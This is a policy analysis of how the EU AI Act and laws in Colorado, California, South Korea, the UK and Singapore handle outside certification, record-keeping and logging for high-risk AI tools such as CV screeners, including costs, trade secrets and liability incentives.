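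The ban on access by others could hinder outside certification, because the employer usually holds the applicants' data and the text has no exception for passing them to the vendor or a certifier. A cautious employer could run the certifier's test on its own computers and release only the totals. The certifier would then have to trust that the employer ran the test correctly, or watch the test without seeing the individual data. A certifier could also recruit volunteers and rely on their explicit consent instead of Article 4a, but volunteers may differ from ordinary applicants.

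If the vendor corrects a bias in March and deletes the data, as the deletion rule requires, it can't use them to test whether an update in June has brought the bias back. It would have to collect new data and justify doing so again.

### Can vendors protect their secrets?

A vendor has good reasons not to show its tool to everyone. A competitor could copy its training methods, and applicants who knew exactly how the tool scored CVs could tailor theirs to it. Keeping a copy of the model or logs outside the company also gives hackers another place to steal them from.

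Concerns about trade secrets are stronger reasons against publication than against confidential access. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities, notified bodies and others who help apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when it is no longer needed. Under EU trade secrets law, a company doesn't lose its protection by showing a secret to someone who is bound to keep it confidential.

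Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to question a model from outside, and they think technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the security risk low. For the CV tool, an assessor could run tests on the vendor's premises and take away only the results. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for police and migration authorities that develop certain high-risk systems themselves. The technical documentation stays on their premises, where inspectors with security clearance can read it.

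An assessor who tests a model on the vendor's computers needs to know that customers get the same model. The vendor can give the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified model to compare later with the fingerprint of the version in use. Neither the testing nor the comparison requires a copy of the model to leave the vendor's premises.

Applicants have less access than assessors, but a vendor or employer can't refuse an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice held that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the applicant's rights against the company's.

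### Who pays, and what relief do small firms get?

The vendor pays for its documentation, its quality system and any outside assessor, and will try to recover the money through its prices. The employer pays for human oversight, and for the logs if the tool runs on its own servers. Applicants and recruiters lose some privacy. Applicants are also harmed by any fault that nobody finds because the employer saved money on logging or monitoring.

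Small vendors pay more relative to their size because many of the costs are fixed. By the study's method, a firm with no quality system would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year if it had 10 employees, and €264,000 to €401,000 if it had 100. The smaller firm would pay more than six times as much per employee.

The 2026 amendment therefore lets all small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, meet parts of the quality-system requirement in a simplified way. Previously, only firms with fewer than 10 employees could do this. The Commission's staff estimated that the change would benefit about 7,000 more companies. The savings could be large, since setting up the quality system is the largest cost item in the study, at €80,100 to €160,100 for a firm with 100 employees. The amount saved depends on guidelines the Commission has promised but not yet issued.

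Small and medium-sized firms can also submit simplified technical documentation, and notified bodies must consider their size when setting fees. BSI's discounts range from 10% for medium-sized firms to 20% for the smallest. The amendment extends some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission's staff expected simpler documents to save these companies about €2,000 per system.

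Even with this relief, a small vendor's product must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems, because a CV-screening tool from a firm with eight employees can wrongly reject as many applicants as one from a firm with eight hundred.

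## What do rules and proposals outside the EU require?

Colorado, California, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore have no general law that requires outside certification or real-time logging for decisions about jobs, credit or education. New York City is an exception because it requires a yearly bias audit. Colorado and California do make employers keep records much longer than the EU's AI Act does, and South Korea encourages certification.

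### Colorado

Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect. The state passed a broad act in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The governor signed a narrower law on 14 May. It drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

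The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. A tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A CV-screening tool therefore qualifies even if a recruiter confirms every rejection. This test is much harder to avoid than New York's, under which an employer can claim that the recruiter's judgement carried more weight than the score.

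Neither the vendor nor the employer needs an outside assessor. The vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations to the employer, and tell the employer about important updates. The vendor must keep version numbers and lists of changes for three years. For three years after each decision, the employer must keep the records it reasonably needs to show compliance.

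Colorado's law gives version numbers only as an example of what an employer's records may include, and it doesn't mention automatic logging. An employer could probably comply by keeping its notices, the tool's version number and the results of any human reviews, without keeping the applicant's score. Colorado requires employers to keep records six times as long as the AI Act's minimum for logs, but an investigator may learn less from them.

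Suppose the tool scores an applicant in Denver at 38 on 7 February 2028, and the employer rejects her on 21 February. By 22 March, the employer must send her a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer must also tell her how to find out the tool's name, its version and the kinds of personal data it used. It must keep its records until at least 21 February 2031. Under the AI Act's minimum retention period, it could delete the log of her score in August 2028.

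She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, such as her CV, and must not default to the tool's output.

However, the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an employer rejects 160,000 applicants a year and 2% of them ask for a ten-minute review, the reviews take about 533 hours, or roughly a third of one full-time job. A large employer would struggle to argue that this is commercially unreasonable. If half of the rejected applicants asked, it would need about eight full-time reviewers and would have a stronger argument.

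Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if correction seems possible. An employer can send a missing notice in that time, but it can't recreate a record it never kept.

The attorney general also has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and held a hearing on a draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for the obligations to begin at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and that those words are undefined. That is a fair complaint about the detailed rules, but companies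 have known about the three-year record-keeping duty since May. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

### California

California has two sets of rules that could apply to the same hiring tool. The first is part of the state's consumer privacy law. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), its provisions on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only by businesses subject to the privacy law, for example because their yearly revenue exceeds about $26 million.

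California's privacy rules cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool that scores CVs falls outside the rules if the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The same tool could therefore be covered in Colorado but not by California's privacy rules. A log of how long recruiters spend on each applicant could help settle whether California's rules apply, so some employers have a reason not to keep one.

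A covered employer must tell applicants about the tool before using it and must normally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An outside test would be good evidence of both, but the rules don't require one. The employer writes its own risk assessment and keeps it for five years or as long as it uses the tool, whichever is longer.

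The second set of rules comes from California's Civil Rights Council and took effect in October 2025. The rules apply to employers with at least five employees and cover software that only helps a person decide, so a recruiter's involvement doesn't exempt the tool. Employers must keep an automated system's inputs and outputs for four years. These would normally include the CV and the score, so the record-keeping duty is stronger than Colorado's and, for hiring, more specific than the AI Act's. The rules don't require employers to share the records with anyone in real time.

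The same rules give employers a reason to test for bias. If an applicant sues for discrimination, the court can consider whether the employer tested the tool, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A careful outside assessment could help the employer's defence, but if the employer ignored a problem that an assessment found, that assessment could help the applicant.

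A company that hires in both California and Europe can't adopt the longest retention period everywhere. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies keeping personal data only if it comes from EU or member state law. The employer would need another reason to keep a French applicant's CV for four years, so it should set each deletion date by where the person applied.

### Should certified companies get legal protection?

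Some US state bills would have the government license private bodies to verify AI systems. Under California's SB 813, for example, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would designate the verifiers and could withdraw their designation. Verification would be voluntary, but a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by its AI.

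Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that California had enacted SB 813. One short news article is weak evidence, and any enacted version could differ greatly from the original bill, so companies should check the state's official record before relying on this report.

The argument for legal protection is that few developers will volunteer for a demanding assessment if they gain nothing from it. Developers also can't easily predict what a court will consider reasonable care for a new technology. A specialist verifier could update its criteria faster than a legislature could amend a law.

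The main objection to the incentive is that it would leave some injured people without compensation. Suppose the maker of software that reads brain scans expects a 1% chance each year of losing a €10 million lawsuit. A certificate that defeated every such lawsuit would be worth €100,000 a year to the company, even if the verifier did nothing to improve the software. The company would want the cheapest certificate that a court would accept. If verifiers compete for its fees, they have the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. A patient whose stroke the software missed could then lose her claim because of a careless assessment.

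Weaker protection would keep much of the incentive. The court could presume that a certified company took reasonable care but let the patient disprove this, for instance with logs showing that the company ignored a run of missed strokes. The company could also lose its protection if it withheld information from the verifier or changed the software after the tests.

The original bill would have made little difference to hiring. A rejected applicant's claim usually concerns discrimination or lost income, not an injury or damaged property, so the vendor of a CV tool would gain little protection from a certificate. (Congress is also considering proposals on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, but these address a different class of system.)

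### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the EU's AI Act in the range of systems it covers. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, loan decisions, medical devices, public services, pupil assessment and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies decide whether their system is high-impact, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm it.

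A company responsible for a high-impact system must manage the system's risks, arrange human oversight and protect users. As far as technically possible, it must also be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. These duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products or services that use it. An employer that only uses a hiring tool it bought may therefore not be covered, whereas the AI Act does give such an employer duties.

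Under Article 30, the government may support private bodies that verify and certify AI, and companies must "endeavour" to obtain a certificate before they offer a high-impact system. A company that tried and failed, or decided that the price was too high, could argue that it had complied. Public procurement provides a stronger incentive, because government bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to certified products. This could matter a lot to a vendor that sells to ministries, but hardly at all to one that sells only to private employers.

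South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, has offered a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI since 2023. The Korean Act doesn't create a compulsory system for checking such certifiers comparable to the EU's designation of notified bodies.

The record-keeping duty covers documents showing what the company did to make the system safe and reliable. A 2025 draft of the implementing decree proposed keeping these for five years. They resemble the AI Act's technical documentation more than its logs, and a company could keep a complete set without recording any applicant's score.

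The penalties are mild, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or less than €20,000. A company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large vendor, losing priority in public contracts could easily cost more than the fine.

### The United Kingdom

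The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Equality law and data protection law apply to a hiring tool, but neither requires an outside assessor. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It also criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

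#### Why start with the assessors?

The government has concentrated on the people who assess AI, not on the systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve the quality of assessments:

- certify or register individual assessors
- certify particular methods, such as a bias audit
- accredit the firms that carry out assessments

It chose to start with individuals and left the certification of AI products out of scope. Its main reason was that the market isn't mature enough for the other two options. Standards for assessing AI are still developing, so certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. Certification could also make it harder for firms to change a method when a better one appears.

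Cost and delay were further concerns. The roadmap cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average and that many companies decided against it because of the price. It would also be hard to write accreditation requirements that cover all firms, because their services vary so much. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) was running only a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

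The training and certification of assessors also needed improvement. The roadmap estimated that the UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies, but UKAS had not accredited any of the organisations that certified competence in AI assurance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained their own auditors, because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use.

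Starting with assessors' skills is sensible, because a certificate for a hiring tool means little if the assessor can't test such tools. But the plan doesn't change who pays the assessor, and certification alone didn't keep the auditors in Gujarat honest.

The roadmap addresses access more directly. It notes that assessors may need anything from a few documents to the inner workings of a model, and that vendors often refuse to share them. It proposes mapping what different assessments require and then writing guidelines. Vendors could still refuse, so an assessor's best protection for now is to settle access in the contract before starting work.

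#### What has the government delivered?

The consortium that will develop the profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, a professional body for computing, leads the consortium. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, among the consortium's members. In its first year, the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the map of information that assessors need. A register of qualified assessors would come later, possibly beginning with AI auditors.

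The government also promised £11 million for new assessment methods, focused on highly capable AI. The OECD listed the fund as active in July (*UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund*, 2026). The fund includes a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which asked for evidence until 9 October on the testing problems it should tackle first (Crick, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, 2026). The UK therefore has the institutions it planned, but no assessor holds the new qualification yet.

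#### The toolkit for public bodies

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is guidance for public-sector teams that build, buy or use AI. A team lists a system's risks, scores the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. For example, if a ministry rated the risk of its CV tool unfairly rejecting applicants as 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, the risk would score 12 out of 25. The team would then compare this score with the level of risk the ministry accepts and choose how to respond.

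Several of the suggested responses would suit a hiring tool. People outside the project team can test it, and outside experts can try to make it fail. The team can log the tool's processes and outcomes so that others can audit it, and set alerts for when its performance differs from earlier tests. Depending on the context, the alerts could include "real-time flagging of potential incidents".

All of this is optional, and the toolkit sets no retention period for logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander also criticise it for not specifying how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves. A colleague in the same organisation could count as independent of the project team. The toolkit also suggests responding to poor accuracy by telling users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. That might be acceptable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it doesn't protect a job applicant,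 who never agreed to take the risk.

### Singapore

Singapore relies on voluntary testing. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the government set up, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The firms tested complete applications, such as a medical summary tool or a customer service chatbot, and not only the models inside them.

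The foundation reported in May 2025 that 17 organisations had worked with 16 testing firms. It drew four main lessons, which would also apply to a hiring tool:

| Lesson from the pilot | What it would mean for a CV tool |
|---|---|
| Decide which risks matter in the particular setting | Test for unfair rejections before testing for rude language |
| Don't expect suitable test data to exist already | Create CVs with career gaps, two columns and foreign degrees |
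| Test the steps inside the application as well as its final output | Check the extracted text as well as the score |
| Use AI models to judge the results, but with care | Have people check a sample of the judgements |

The third lesson could have caught the two-column fault before release.

The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test real applications within a few months, and that people still have to make many of the decisions. It is weak evidence on whether outsiders find more problems than insiders, because it had no comparison group. The participants also volunteered, so the organisations with the most to hide probably stayed away. In July 2025, the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, also voluntary.

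### Has anyone combined certification with real-time logging?

| Jurisdiction | Decisions covered | Outside assessor required? | Records and minimum retention | Who checks the assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Eight listed fields, and AI in regulated products | Mainly for biometrics and regulated products | Automatic logs, 6 months | National authorities |
| Colorado | Education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health, public services | No | Compliance records, 3 years | No scheme |
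| California | Jobs, lending, housing, education, health | No | Data from hiring tools, 4 years; risk assessments, 5 years | No scheme under these rules |
| South Korea | Listed fields, including hiring and loans | No, but encouraged | Safety documents, 5 years in the 2025 draft | No compulsory scheme |
| United Kingdom | No AI-specific list | No | No AI-specific period | UKAS, if they seek accreditation |
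| Singapore | No AI-specific list | No | No AI-specific period | No compulsory scheme |

None of these jurisdictions requires both outside certification and real-time logging for consequential decisions. The EU comes closest to requiring certification, but not for hiring, credit or education, and its high-risk obligations haven't taken effect. California's employment rules come closest to preserving the evidence an applicant would need, but they don't require anyone to review it while the tool is running.

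If a country required both third-party certification and real-time logging, a vendor that already complied with the AI Act could reuse much of its work. The certifier could start from the vendor's technical documentation, the vendor's quality management system would already cover testing and complaints, and its tool would already log events automatically.

The outside assessment would be the largest addition for the vendor of a CV tool. It would require a certifier with access to the tool, tests of a named version and an agreed way to approve updates.

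For real-time logging, the vendor would have to add a live connection to a monitor, alerts and a way to pause the tool while it is scoring applicants. The employer would have to supply some records, because the tool has no record of whom the employer hired. Their contract would therefore have to require the employer to share that information, with applicants' names removed where possible.

The vendor might also have to keep its records for longer. If the new rule copied Colorado's three years, a complaint in 2031 could involve a version of the tool that the vendor retired in 2028, so the vendor should keep a working copy of that version as well as the logs. A company that sells face-recognition software would have less to add, since it may already need a notified body under the AI Act. Most of its new work would be in the real-time monitoring.
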